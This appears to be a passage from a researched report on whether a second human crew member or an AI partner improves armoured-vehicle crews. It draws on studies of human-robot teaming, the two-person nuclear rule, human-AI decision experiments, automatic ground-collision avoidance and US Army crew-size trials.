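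Talking seems to be part of the explanation. *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction* (Burke, Murphy and colleagues, 2004) discusses a study of 28 robot operators. Those who talked more with their teammates about the task understood the situation better and found the victim more often. In a typical search, one person drove the robot while a teammate handled its safety line and helped interpret the pictures. A camera a few centimetres above the ground gives a confusing view of a collapsed building, and someone who isn't driving has more time to compare that view with what the team already knows about the site.

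Neither result isolates the effect of the second person. Operators who understand a scene well have more to say about it, so good understanding could lead to talking as well as result from it. More skilled operators might also understand more and talk more. The ninefold figure is so large that applying it to other vehicles without a controlled comparison would be unwise.

Matheson, Donmez and colleagues compared eight lone operators with eight pairs in a simulator experiment, *The Impact of Single-Operator Versus Team Tele-Operation of a Search Vehicle* (2013). The remotely driven vehicle carries sensors to look for chemical, radioactive and other hazards before people enter a building. Lone operators drove it with a keyboard and ran its sensors with a mouse. In the pairs, one person drove and the other ran the sensors and gave directions. Each lone operator or pair searched a tunnel for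 a gas leak and a school for three sources of radiation.

The pairs finished both missions significantly faster. In the school, which was harder to drive through, lone operators looked back and forth between the two screens about twice as often as the two members of a pair combined. But the pairs did not make significantly fewer errors or hit significantly fewer obstacles, and their members did not report a lower workload. Errors and collisions were uncommon in both groups, typically about one per mission, so eight pairs were too few to rule out a small improvement. Matheson and colleagues also cite an experiment from 2000 in which pairs who only had to steer a simulated vehicle were faster than individuals and did less damage in collisions.

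Whether a second person helps depends on more than whether the two have distinct roles. Distinct roles make it harder to loaf, because everyone can see whose job has not been done, and they probably account for the faster missions in Matheson's experiment. But Skitka's crews also had distinct roles, with only the pilot flying and pressing buttons and only the co-pilot doing the multiplication, and they missed as much as people working alone.

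A better explanation is that the second person did different work in each case. Someone steering a robot through rubble has little attention left for finding victims, so a teammate who studies the pictures does a job that would otherwise go largely undone. In Skitka's simulation and the Berlin plant, the second person repeated a check that the first could already do, on a machine that was nearly always right. The rescue pairs were also free to talk, unlike the Berlin pairs. Searching keeps people occupied, while monitoring a reliable machine leaves them with nothing to do for long periods.

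Automation can change the job of a second crew member in an armoured vehicle. When a gun and a robot both need constant attention, a second person has plenty of useful work. Once software drives, searches and aims reliably, that person's main job is to watch for its rare mistakes. The benefits that armies have seen from larger crews in hand-operated vehicles may therefore be a poor guide to what a second person will add to a highly automated one.

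When a task needs two people, both need to see the same things. Burke (2006), in *RSVP*, studied 25 two-person rescue teams that searched a rubble pile with a robot. Sometimes both members could see the robot's view, and sometimes they could not. Sharing the view predicted how many mannequins the team found, and Burke concluded that it may improve performance. The effect was barely statistically significant, and differences between the two training sites made it harder to interpret. Teams whose members were apart did no worse than teams whose members were together, which is mildly encouraging for crews that operate a vehicle from different places.

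### The second person as a veto

A second person can also prevent a wrongful act by withholding consent. The best-known example is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The US version requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone works on a nuclear weapon or its critical launch equipment, and each must know the procedure well enough to recognise when the other departs from it. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

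The two-person rule requires both officers to establish that a nuclear launch order is authentic, and it stops either of them from launching alone without such an order. It does not require them to judge whether the attack is wise. If a genuine order rests on a false warning, both officers may follow it correctly. Requiring both to consent protects against a rogue or confused colleague, but offers little protection against a mistake passed down to both of them through the chain of command.

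Requiring two people to consent makes wrongful action rarer, but it also lets either of them block rightful action. Suppose that each crew member agrees to fire 1 per cent of the time when the crew should not fire and refuses 5 per cent of the time when it should, and that they decide independently. The table compares three rules.

| Rule for firing | Fires when it should not | Fails to fire when it should |
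|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 1% | 5% |
| Both must consent | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Either can fire alone | 1.99% | 0.25% |

With joint consent, the crew fires wrongly only if both people make that mistake, so the rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. But both must also agree when firing is right, which happens 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent, of the time. The crew fails to act in the other 9.75 per cent of those cases. Letting either person fire alone makes wrongful firing more likely and failure to act less likely. This is the natural rule for a vehicle that must keep fighting after losing a crew member, but it prevents the second person from vetoing a shot.

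The value of joint consent depends on how many of the possible targets are hostile. If 100 of 1,000 are hostile, one person deciding alone would wrongly fire on about 9 of the other 900 and fail to fire on 5 of the hostile ones. Joint consent would reduce the wrongful attacks to about 0.1 and raise the failures to fire to about 10. If 900 of the 1,000 were hostile, it would prevent only one wrongful attack while raising the failures to fire from 45 to about 88. A crew patrolling a town could therefore reasonably want a different rule from a crew facing an armoured assault.

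Joint consent is a worse trade when the two crew members' errors are dependent. By the handbook's formula, moderate dependence raises the rate of wrongful firing under joint consent from 0.01 to 0.15 per cent, while failures to fire fall only from 9.75 to about 9.1 per cent.

Nuclear forces face an extreme version of this conflict. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, a blog post, quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan as saying that American leaders during the Cold War demanded that the weapons always be ready, even after a catastrophic attack, but that there never be a serious accident or an unauthorised use. Requiring another person's consent helps prevent accidents and unauthorised use, but makes it less certain that the weapons will be ready when needed.

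A veto is of little use to a crew member who cannot see the target. Mobility Engineering's *CROWS Second Screen Boosts Situational Awareness For Vehicle Crews* describes how a US Army unit in Afghanistan addressed this with a cable that carried the gunner's sight picture to a screen in front of the commander. During a Taliban ambush, a gunner in the back of an armoured vehicle was aiming a remotely operated machine gun at what looked like a legitimate target. The commander looked at the screen and ordered him not to fire. The gunner said afterwards that he would probably have reached the same decision alone, but might not have.

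This is a single incident, told by soldiers who wanted the second screen in every vehicle, but it does show a veto working. The commander could see the target, had more experience than the gunner, and had time to say no because the gunner had paused. The same cable also makes their errors less independent, since a fault in the gun's camera would now mislead both of them. The commander's experience reduces that risk but cannot remove it.

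The gunner's pause mattered because that gun needed a human to fire it. If a gun fires unless somebody objects, and either crew member can stop it, a wrongful attack happens only when both fail to object, so the arithmetic is the same as for joint consent. But each may now fail to object because of boredom or distraction as well as bad judgement. The 1 per cent in the example would be far too low for people who miss a third of the events their automation fails to flag, as Skitka's participants did.

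### Can more people make a system less safe?

Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding people can be harmful as well as wasteful. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that this could increase the danger it was supposed to reduce. His argument rests on three mechanisms.

One problem with redundancy is common-mode error, in which a part added as a backup causes the whole system to fail. For example, a guard added for security might be a thief or a terrorist. If each guard has a hypothetical 0.1 per cent chance of being one, a force of ten has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one. Extra guards help against attackers from outside, but each is another person with access. The two-person rule limits this danger because a single insider cannot act without a colleague's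 consent.

Another is social shirking, Sagan's term for the loafing that the Berlin group measured. The third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they trust the backup. An army might accept a less accurate automated sight because two people will check its markers, or a gunner might send doubtful targets to the commander, expecting the commander to reject the bad ones. The crew could then make more errors than before, even if the second person caught many of them.

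Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation of Sagan's in which each additional person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15 per cent. Crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. In a simple version, one person alone catches 90 per cent of faults, and each added person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Assuming independence, crews of two or three catch 94 per cent, four people catch 91 per cent, and five catch 83 per cent.

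*Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) is a commentary on Sagan's paper, published in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. Later, *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan) turned Sagan's three hypotheses into a computer simulation of a security force that gradually adds guards. The results supported two of the three, including the claim about common-mode error. Such a simulation can show that Sagan's reasoning is coherent, but not how often real guard forces become less safe as they grow, because the modeller has to assume the strength of each effect.

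Sagan's arithmetic is less discouraging for a vehicle than for a guard force, since it still shows a gain when a crew grows from one to two. With the 15-point loss, two people catch 94 per cent of faults where one caught 90, but with the 25 per cent loss that Cymek measured, they catch just over 89. Small changes in how much each person slackens, or in how much both rely on the same information, could therefore determine whether two people catch more faults than one.

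## Can an AI replace the second crew member?

An AI partner might avoid some of the lapses that occur when two people watch the same automation, because it does not get bored or check less carefully when a colleague is also checking. But a second crew member does several jobs, and an AI that is good at one may be useless at another. The AI can perform tasks while the human checks its work, check the human's work, or take over when the human fails.

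| The AI's job | What it requires | How it can break down |
|---|---|---|
| Perform tasks while the human checks | Software that does the task well, and a human with the time and information to judge it | The human stops checking, or cannot tell what the software is doing |
| Check the human's work | Information the human does not have, and warnings the human takes seriously | It misses what the human misses, or gives so many false alarms that the human ignores it |
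| Take over when the human fails | A reliable sign of failure, access to the controls, and an action that is safe without further instructions | It interrupts a human who is in control, fails to act, or has no safe action available |

A single product, such as the Army's planned "virtual crewmember", may do more than one of these jobs. The X-62A, an F-16 the US Air Force has modified for autonomous flight, is a clear case of an AI performing a task while humans check it. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes flights in which pilots took off, used a tablet to hand control to the AI, and stood by as it practised evading simulated missiles. Unlike a test pilot, a gunner or driver with other work usually cannot give full attention to monitoring an AI.

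### A software pilot in a drone crew

Researchers in Arizona tested what happens when software takes a crew member's place. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a simulated drone with a crew of three. The navigator planned the route, the pilot set the drone's course, height and speed, and the photographer took pictures. At each target, the navigator had to tell the pilot what was coming, the pilot and photographer had to agree on height and speed, and the photographer had to confirm that the picture was good, all by text chat.

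The Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot using a computer model of human memory, attention and skill. The Air Force paid for earlier work on the project, and the Office of Naval Research paid for this experiment. McNeese, Demir and colleagues later published the comparison in a journal article, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018).

Thirty teams each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. Ten teams had the software as their pilot, ten had a novice, and ten had an experimenter who knew the task well and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. The navigators and photographers were always students. Scores in the table are out of 1,000, and higher is better.

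| Average score | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's overall result | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own performance | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |

The software flew significantly worse than the novices, but the overall results of teams with the software and teams with a novice pilot did not differ significantly. Teams with an expert pilot did better on every measure, and only their overall results improved with practice. The software's own score fell between the first mission and the fourth, while the novices' scores rose.

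Before the experiment, the software averaged 889 over 120 test runs in which simple programs played the other two crew members. That was better than the novices did, and far better than the 608 the software scored with people. An AI crew member that performs well in tests with other software may therefore do much worse in a real crew.

One difficulty was language, so the researchers gave participants templates for their messages and warned them against abbreviations and spelling mistakes. If someone typed "haere" for a place called H-area, the software would probably confuse it with "here". Current language models handle such mistakes much better, so this weakness is largely out of date.

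Teams with the software pilot also sent fewer updates on what they were doing and had to repeat requests more often. Good crews tell one another things before anyone asks, and the expert pilot did this deliberately. The software could request what it needed, but it was poor at anticipating what the navigator and photographer would need. Better language skills would not necessarily fix this, because anticipating a teammate's needs requires some model of that person's job.

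The researchers also introduced roadblocks, such as a new target in the middle of a mission. The odds of a team overcoming a roadblock were about four times as high with an expert pilot as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the software. The difference between the novices and the software was not significant. According to *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, teams with the software pilot were rigid, making fewer changes to how they communicated and controlled the aircraft as conditions changed.

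In four of the 50 missions that the ten teams flew (8 per cent), the software stopped interacting with its teammates, even when their messages were timely and well written. Cooke and colleagues treated the scores from these missions as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates. This is reasonable in a study of teamwork, but the team average of 293 therefore leaves out the failure that would matter most to a crew, since a human whose only partner was this software would have had to work alone.

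In a later experiment, a researcher in another room imitated the software pilot and could make it fail on cue. Over ten missions, teams got better at overcoming faults in their displays but worse at overcoming faults in the pilot's behaviour. In an Arizona State University thesis on crews facing such failures, Lematta found that high-performing teams had more varied exchanges than middling ones. Crews may need to practise working around a faulty AI partner as well as working with one that functions properly.

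How much a crew likes an AI does not show how well it works. In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues told half the teams that their human pilot was software. Those teams gave the pilot more suggestions, liked it more, and reported less workload in the later missions, but they handled targets less efficiently than the other teams.

### Do people and AI make better decisions together?

The drone crews divided the work, but in most research on humans and AI, both work on the same decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together. The table gives differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

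| What the combination is compared with | Difference |
|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the human and the AI | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creative tasks such as writing | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The better of the two, where the human was better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

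AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. When the task in the same experiments was identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to overrule the AI.

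This complicates human oversight of weapons. If a target-recognition system is more accurate than its gunner, giving the gunner the final decision may reduce accuracy, and the gunner may be least able to correct the system where its advantage is greatest. But law, ethics or safety may still rule out full automation, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the useful comparison is then between a human with an AI and a human alone. By that comparison, adding an AI was a clear improvement.

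Designers often try to help people judge an AI's advice by displaying its confidence or explaining its reasoning. Neither made a significant difference on average. Dividing a task in advance, so that the AI does only the parts it is better at, may be more promising. Only three of the experiments tried this, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant.

These results are a baseline and should not be read as a forecast for vehicle crews. The participants included students, doctors and people doing paid tasks online, and results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's AI systems. More recent work offers little direct evidence about vehicle crews. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* describes people working with a GPT-4-based system to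 extract results from medical studies, a task that does not have to be done within seconds. The X-62A flights tested whether an AI could fly certain manoeuvres, not whether a pilot and an AI do better than two people.

### When the human and the AI miss the same threat

People may put in less effort when they work with a machine, as they do when they work with a human colleague. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students in Berlin search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except for a small window that the student moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked.

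Some students worked alone, while others received pictures on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot arm was only for show, and the researchers had decided in advance what it would miss. It marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the pictures, then missed five of the last 24. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while students working with the robot found 3.3.

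The two groups uncovered about the same area and spent about the same time on each picture. Both said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The students working with the robot seem to have looked at some defects without noticing them, a problem that the record of where they looked did not show.

The evidence for the difference is modest because it is based on five defects. The result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test of the researchers' prediction that students would do worse with the robot.

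Even so, the robot was useful. It missed 5 of 96 defects, or 5.2 per cent, and the students working with it missed about a third of those. Assuming the students accepted all the robot's correct marks, each student and robot together missed about 1.8 per cent of defects, compared with about 20 per cent for students working alone. If the students working with the robot had been as attentive as those working alone, the combined figure would have been about 0.8 per cent, so inattention roughly doubled the number of missed defects.

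The same calculation applies to a gunner and an automated sight. Suppose that the AI misses 5 per cent of threats and a human working alone misses 10 per cent. The share that both miss is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(AI misses) × *P*(human misses what the AI missed).

If an AI misses 5 per cent of cases and a human misses 10 per cent, how many they both miss depends on whether their errors are independent. If they are, the human misses 10 per cent of the cases the AI missed, so both miss 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent, of all cases. If the human instead misses 60 per cent of the cases the AI missed, both miss 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 per cent, which is six times as many.

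| Human misses, out of the threats the AI missed | Both miss | Missed threats in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 0.5% | 5 |
| 34% (the rate in the circuit-board experiment) | 1.7% | 17 |
| 60% | 3% | 30 |
| 100% | 5% | 50 |

Even a careful human can miss 60 per cent of the threats that the AI misses, because both find the same threats difficult. A tank under a camouflage net, for example, is hard for both to see. Suppose the AI misses 50 of 1,000 threats, and the human misses 30 of those 50. If the human also misses 70 of the 950 that the AI found, the human's overall miss rate is still only 10 per cent.

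A more accurate partner can therefore be a worse one if it tends to miss the same threats as the first human. By the handbook formula for moderate dependence, two humans who each miss 10 per cent of threats together miss 2.3 per cent. An AI that misses 5 per cent is a worse partner than a second human if the first human also misses more than about 46 per cent of the threats the AI misses. An army choosing between the two would need to measure how often the first human and each partner miss the same threats, which separate accuracy tests do not measure.

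Improving the AI can even lead the operator and the AI together to miss more. Suppose the AI's miss rate falls from 5 to 4 per cent, but the operator comes to trust it more and now misses 60 per cent of what the AI misses, up from 34 per cent. The share that both miss rises from 1.7 to 2.4 per cent. Such a change in behaviour is plausible. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites research that found no loafing beside a moderately reliable human colleague, and other research in which people worked harder to make up for a poor one.

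Designers can make the errors more independent by giving the AI a different sensor or by hiding its marks until the human has searched. However, a second sensor adds weight and expense, and the AI saves less time and effort if the operator has to search first. Having the AI check only after the human has finished also prevents its marks from guiding the search, but it might not prevent loafing.

### A system that acts when the pilot cannot

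Fighter aircraft provide the best evidence that a machine can take over successfully. A hard turn can make a pilot pass out, and a pilot who is disoriented or concentrating on a target may fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them.

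Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* explains the trigger. The system uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain to compare where the aircraft is heading with the ground ahead, and starts a recovery at the last instant. In simplified form, it acts when

height above the terrain ahead ≤ height needed to recover + safety margin.

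Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft in a dive needs 300 metres to level out and the ground collision avoidance system allows a margin of 50 metres. The system leaves the pilot in control at 400 metres, because the pilot can still recover. At 350 metres it takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) says the system warns the pilot first and intervenes if the pilot does not respond.

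Waiting until the last instant is important because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would have good reason to switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, lists as a design requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

The system has saved pilots in flight as well as in tests. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the system took over. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported four pilots saved when it covered the same case. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* later reported a total of 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved.

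These counts come from organisations that developed or use the system, but when an aircraft pulls out of a dive while its pilot is unconscious, the recovery is hard to explain in any other way. The counts do not give a success rate, because that would also require the number of times the system should have acted but did not. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, but a developer's estimate is weaker evidence than the saves.

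Auto GCAS works so well because its task is unusually simple. It can detect a problem from the flight path alone, without diagnosing the pilot. Pilots almost never intend to hit the ground, so there is little to decide, and climbing with the wings level is nearly always a safe response.

Few jobs in a tank are like this. If the driver of a moving tank passes out, stopping may prevent a collision but leave the tank exposed to enemy fire. If the gunner passes out, an AI that takes over the gun has to decide what to shoot, and no default action is safe in every case. Even in aircraft, the system saves the pilot from only one danger, whereas an AI that replaced an airline co-pilot might have to land the aircraft.

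The system also depends on other equipment. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, which engineers must convert before the system can work. One of these aircraft crashed into the sea in January 2026, before Taiwan had fitted the system. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system might not have prevented the crash, because it gets its data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reported in October that Taiwan's version was still in testing. Israel is also about to fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

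In December 2025, another Taiwanese pilot passed out during a hard manoeuvre, and his F-16 fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. A pilot flying alongside called him repeatedly over the radio until he woke up and climbed away. The other pilot understood the problem but could not reach the controls. Auto GCAS can take the controls itself, so it would not have needed to wake him.

### What a human colleague adds

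When the crew is aboard, the clearest difference between an AI and a second crew member is that the AI cannot do physical work, such as changing a track, clearing a jammed gun or pulling an injured driver from the seat. A remote crew loses less by replacing a person with an AI, because nobody is on the vehicle to do this work anyway.

A human colleague may also bring independent judgement, but this comes from having different information or experience and is not unique to people. The commander in Afghanistan who overruled his gunner, for example, saw the same picture but had more experience. An AI that compares a target with the reported positions of friendly vehicles could catch an error that two tired soldiers would both make. It would not help if those reports were wrong, whereas a colleague might recognise the vehicle or remember that another unit had changed its route.

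A crew member's ability to refuse an immoral order is harder to replace. Designers can program a gun not to fire at a listed hospital, and pressure from a superior does not weaken that rule. But the rule covers only cases that someone foresaw, and anyone with access to the software can change it. A human can object to an immoral order that nobody anticipated, though people often obey such orders. A second crew member therefore makes refusal possible but does not guarantee it.

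A second person can also be held to account. Investigators can question both crew members about what they saw and why they agreed, and a military court can punish either of them, but not an AI. Blaming the remaining crew member is unfair if they had no realistic way to check what the AI was doing. SlashGear notes a similar concern that AI in combat aircraft could remove a layer of accountability.

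Unclear responsibility can affect performance as well as justice. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* cites an experiment with 140 people in which diffusion of responsibility helped explain why people loafed in larger and more scattered teams. Making one operator clearly responsible for the AI's actions may help, but the students in Berlin already felt responsible when they overlooked the robot's mistakes.

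The US Army has considered giving AI a larger role without removing the second person. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020) expect technology to serve increasingly as a "full-fledged team member". But the design they studied assigned two people to operate each vehicle, including the robotic ones.

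## Can two soldiers fight an armoured vehicle built for three?

Sweden's S-tank, in service from the early 1970s, had a crew of three, but the armour writer Ogorkiewicz described it as really a two-man tank that one man could operate in an emergency. Campbell and colleagues, who reviewed his articles for their 1982 study, attribute the small crew to Sweden's reliance on conscripts, who had to be ready to fight soon after mobilisation. Leaving out the loader reduced both the number of soldiers needed and the time it took to train them.

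The tank could manage with so few people because one person could both drive and shoot. The gun did not turn separately from the hull, so the driver aimed it by moving the whole tank. The driver could not do both at once, because the tank had to stop and point straight at its target before it fired. Critics saw this as its main fault, though Ogorkiewicz thought they exaggerated. In a vehicle that fires on the move, one person has to drive while another aims.

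Many French tanks of 1940 had two-man crews. Breaking Defense describes a driver in the hull and one soldier in the turret who had to spot the enemy, aim the gun and load it. Most German tanks had a separate man for each of those tasks and consistently outfought the French, who had more tanks and some better ones. The armies also differed in training, radios and tactics, so crew size cannot explain the whole result. An automatic loader would have relieved the French soldier of one task, but he would still have had to stop looking for other enemies while he aimed.

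### A test vehicle without its main test

In the early 1980s the US Army had a test vehicle that either two or three people could operate, so it could measure what the third person adds. The High Survivability Test Vehicle (Lightweight), or HSTV(L), weighed 19 tons and had a 75 mm gun and an automatic loader. Campbell and colleagues planned an extensive comparison of the two crew sizes, but the Army needed the vehicle for higher-priority tests, and they managed only one trial on it, which covered driving.

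Two crews drove a one-mile course, about a quarter of it dirt road and the rest rolling country where they could see only 30 to 50 metres. They drove as fast as the safety rules allowed, stopping twice to take up a position behind cover. After a practice run, each crew drove the course four times.

| Time (minutes:seconds) | Three-man crew | Two-man crew |
|---|---|---|
| Crew 1, hatch open | 4:40 | 4:20 |
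| Crew 1, hatch closed | 4:18 | 3:57 |
| Crew 2, hatch open | 4:15 | 3:33 |
| Crew 2, hatch closed | 4:45 | 4:15 |
| Average | 4:30 | 4:01 |

The crews were faster with two men than with three in all four comparisons, but Campbell and colleagues did not consider the difference statistically reliable. The crews did all their three-man runs first, so they had already driven the course three times before they drove it with two. The commander also stayed aboard during the two-man runs, inactive but ready to step in during an emergency. A driver who knows this may take more risks than one whose commander is absent.

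Speed is a doubtful measure of control, since a driver may finish sooner because nobody is telling him to slow down and look. Most crew members said afterwards that they preferred a crew of three. The drivers, including one whose commander usually said little, felt restricted without the commander's lookout and guidance. They saw poorly on the gunner's side, yet nobody reported the driver and gunner talking during a run. The gunner did not take over the commander's lookout unprompted, so a two-person crew would need to train for it.

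The other trial covered the routine checks before a tank moves off. The researchers used M60A1 tanks because the HSTV(L) was not available. Crews of three and two both took 38 minutes, while crews of four took 22. The three-man crews may have been more thorough than the two-man crews. They wrote down an average of 12.7 faults and overlooked one serious defect, while the two-man crews wrote down three faults and overlooked three serious defects. But the four-man crews overlooked even more, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

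Most of the study's evidence on crew size is therefore opinion. The researchers questioned 40 gunners and tank commanders who had read descriptions of the HSTV(L), and the 15 soldiers and marines who had served on it. Both groups ranked four possible crews for combat, with 1 as the best. The three-man crew had an average rank of 1.05 in the first group and 1.23 in the second, and no two-man crew averaged better than 2.5. Among the two-man crews, both groups preferred a commander and a driver, with no separate gunner.

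Only 5 of 40 experienced tankers who responded thought that cutting the crew from four men to three would affect confidence in the vehicle, but 21 of 39 thought that cutting it from three to two would. Nearly all expected two-man crews to have more trouble passing targets from one vehicle to another. Few had any experience of smaller crews, and the marines and soldiers who knew the HSTV(L) had served on it in crews of three. Many also distrusted the technology. One wrote that a smaller crew "will not work because people don't expect it to work".

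Nobody measured how quickly either crew found targets or how often it hit them. Campbell and colleagues considered this the decisive gap, because the Army needed to know whether a third person improves performance enough to justify adding one. Six soldiers can operate two vehicles with crews of three or three vehicles with crews of two. If soldiers are scarcer than vehicles, the smaller crew is worse only if each of its vehicles achieves less than two-thirds as much as a three-person vehicle. This calculation counts only fighting power. Choosing the smaller crew also puts more guns in the field with fewer people watching each one, which matters if the concern is wrongful use of force.

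An earlier analysis, *Crew Station and Skill Level Assessments for the MICV/ARSV Turret* (Bauer and Walkush, 1976), compared one person with two in the turret of a planned scout vehicle. It charted what the crew would do during roughly the first minute of three imagined encounters with an enemy. A person alone in the turret had to delay and partly neglect reconnaissance to fight. A second person greatly increased the time available for observation in all three encounters.

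The second person also shortened the time between meeting the enemy and hitting them. The gain was small in a night encounter fought with a cannon, but larger in the two encounters fought with the TOW, an anti-tank missile that takes time to reach its target and needs guidance on the way. Bauer and Walkush recommended two people in the turret, making a crew of three with the driver.

Army staff estimated the times in the charts, assuming a well-trained crew in which both people would see and analyse a target in the same time and way. The charts therefore leave out any delay while the two disagree, and any mistake that one of them catches.

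### What the Army's model predicted

By the early 2000s the US Army was again planning a two-soldier tank as part of Future Combat Systems, a programme to replace heavy vehicles with lighter, networked ones. In 2003 Mitchell, Samms, Henthorn and Wojciechowski of the Army Research Laboratory used IMPRINT, the laboratory's program for estimating workload, to compare four arrangements of two-soldier and three-soldier crews. Mitchell and Samms later presented results for the same four arrangements.

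| Arrangement | Who drives | Who shoots | Who watches for threats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunner-driver and commander | Gunner-driver | Gunner-driver | Commander | Cannot shoot on the move |
| Commander-driver and gunner | Commander-driver | Gunner | Gunner | Highest workload of the four |
| Commander-gunner and driver | Driver | Commander-gunner | Commander-gunner | Best arrangement for two |
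| Commander, gunner and driver | Driver | Gunner | Commander and gunner | Two people can search |

Of the possible two-soldier crews, the tankers in 1982 preferred a commander and a driver. This matches the model's best arrangement for two if the commander also does the shooting. The tankers may have had a different division of work in mind, because the HSTV(L) allowed the driver to fire as well. Neither study tested such a pair in a vehicle with targets to find.

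The driver had the highest workload in all four arrangements, even when driving was the only job. *Validation of Improved Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT) Driving Model for Workload Analysis* (Wojciechowski, 2004) describes a simulated driver who steers and controls speed while scanning the ground, recognising the route, judging the distance to the objective, and monitoring the vehicle's tilt and grip. Radio messages arrive at random, and obstacles, enemies and breakdowns interrupt the journey. These demands took the driver to or near the overload limit, so the analysts recommended a driver with no other duties.

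A third soldier therefore helps by sharing the work other than driving, and does not make driving itself any easier. In the best two-soldier arrangement, the driver still only has to drive, but the other soldier has to command, watch for threats, talk to other units, aim and fire. Nobody else is free to look at the target, so the crew has no second opinion on whether to shoot. While that soldier is looking through the gunsight, only the driver can watch for other threats, and the driver also has to watch the road.

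Wojciechowski checked the driving model against published research on driving and distraction, not against soldiers in combat vehicles. That research supports the view that adding a demanding task makes driving worse, but it cannot show whether a particular soldier in a particular vehicle would be overloaded. The result also depends on how analysts rate driving, and they disagree.

Even so, according to Kennedy, the 2003 analysis was the main reason for a decision to increase a planned crew to three soldiers. Mitchell and Samms report that the Army changed two of its requirements documents and that the main contractor's design made the third crew member a gunner. The Army cancelled the planned vehicles in 2009, before it could check the analysis's prediction in a finished tank.

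Other vehicles in the programme kept a requirement for two soldiers. Kennedy compares this with the US Navy's plan for a destroyer with a crew of only 95. The Navy made its crew limit one of the few requirements the programme must not miss, so the limit attracted money and engineering effort. The Army did not give its two-soldier limit that status, and Kennedy saw no comparable effort to prove that two soldiers could do the work. The vehicles' common crew station was also supposed to let one soldier operate a vehicle alone for limited periods, much as one person could operate the S-tank in an emergency.

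### Two soldiers in a modified Bradley

The modelling evidence against a two-soldier crew assumes that a person drives. If automation could drive reliably, the most demanding job would largely disappear, and two people might manage the rest. The Army's tank research centre, TARDEC, set out to test this kind of help with the Mission Enabler Technology Demonstrator (MET-D), a Bradley infantry fighting vehicle with new crew stations, displays and automation.

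The ordinary Bradley has a crew of three, with the driver in the hull and the commander and gunner in the turret. *Use of Crew Augmentation Techniques to Reduce Combat Crew Size* (Anderson, Bryant and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier Army experiment with a Bradley simulator, which found that the vehicle's layout does not suit a smaller crew. If the commander leaves, for example, the two remaining soldiers sit in different parts of the vehicle and cannot easily reach each other's controls. A test that removes a soldier without changing the layout therefore measures the effects of a bad layout as well as those of a smaller crew.

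TARDEC began by listing everything a Bradley crew does to shoot, move, communicate and command. The engineers then looked for tasks they could remove, automate or make easier. To raise performance, they concentrated on the equipment rather than on choosing more able soldiers or training them longer. Over eight weeks between August 2016 and August 2017, soldiers tried a mock-up and a simulation of the vehicle. Their comments shaped the control handle and the screens.

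TARDEC then planned a 30-day field experiment at Fort Stewart, Georgia, with three kinds of crew:

- a traditional crew of three
- a modified crew of three
- a crew of two

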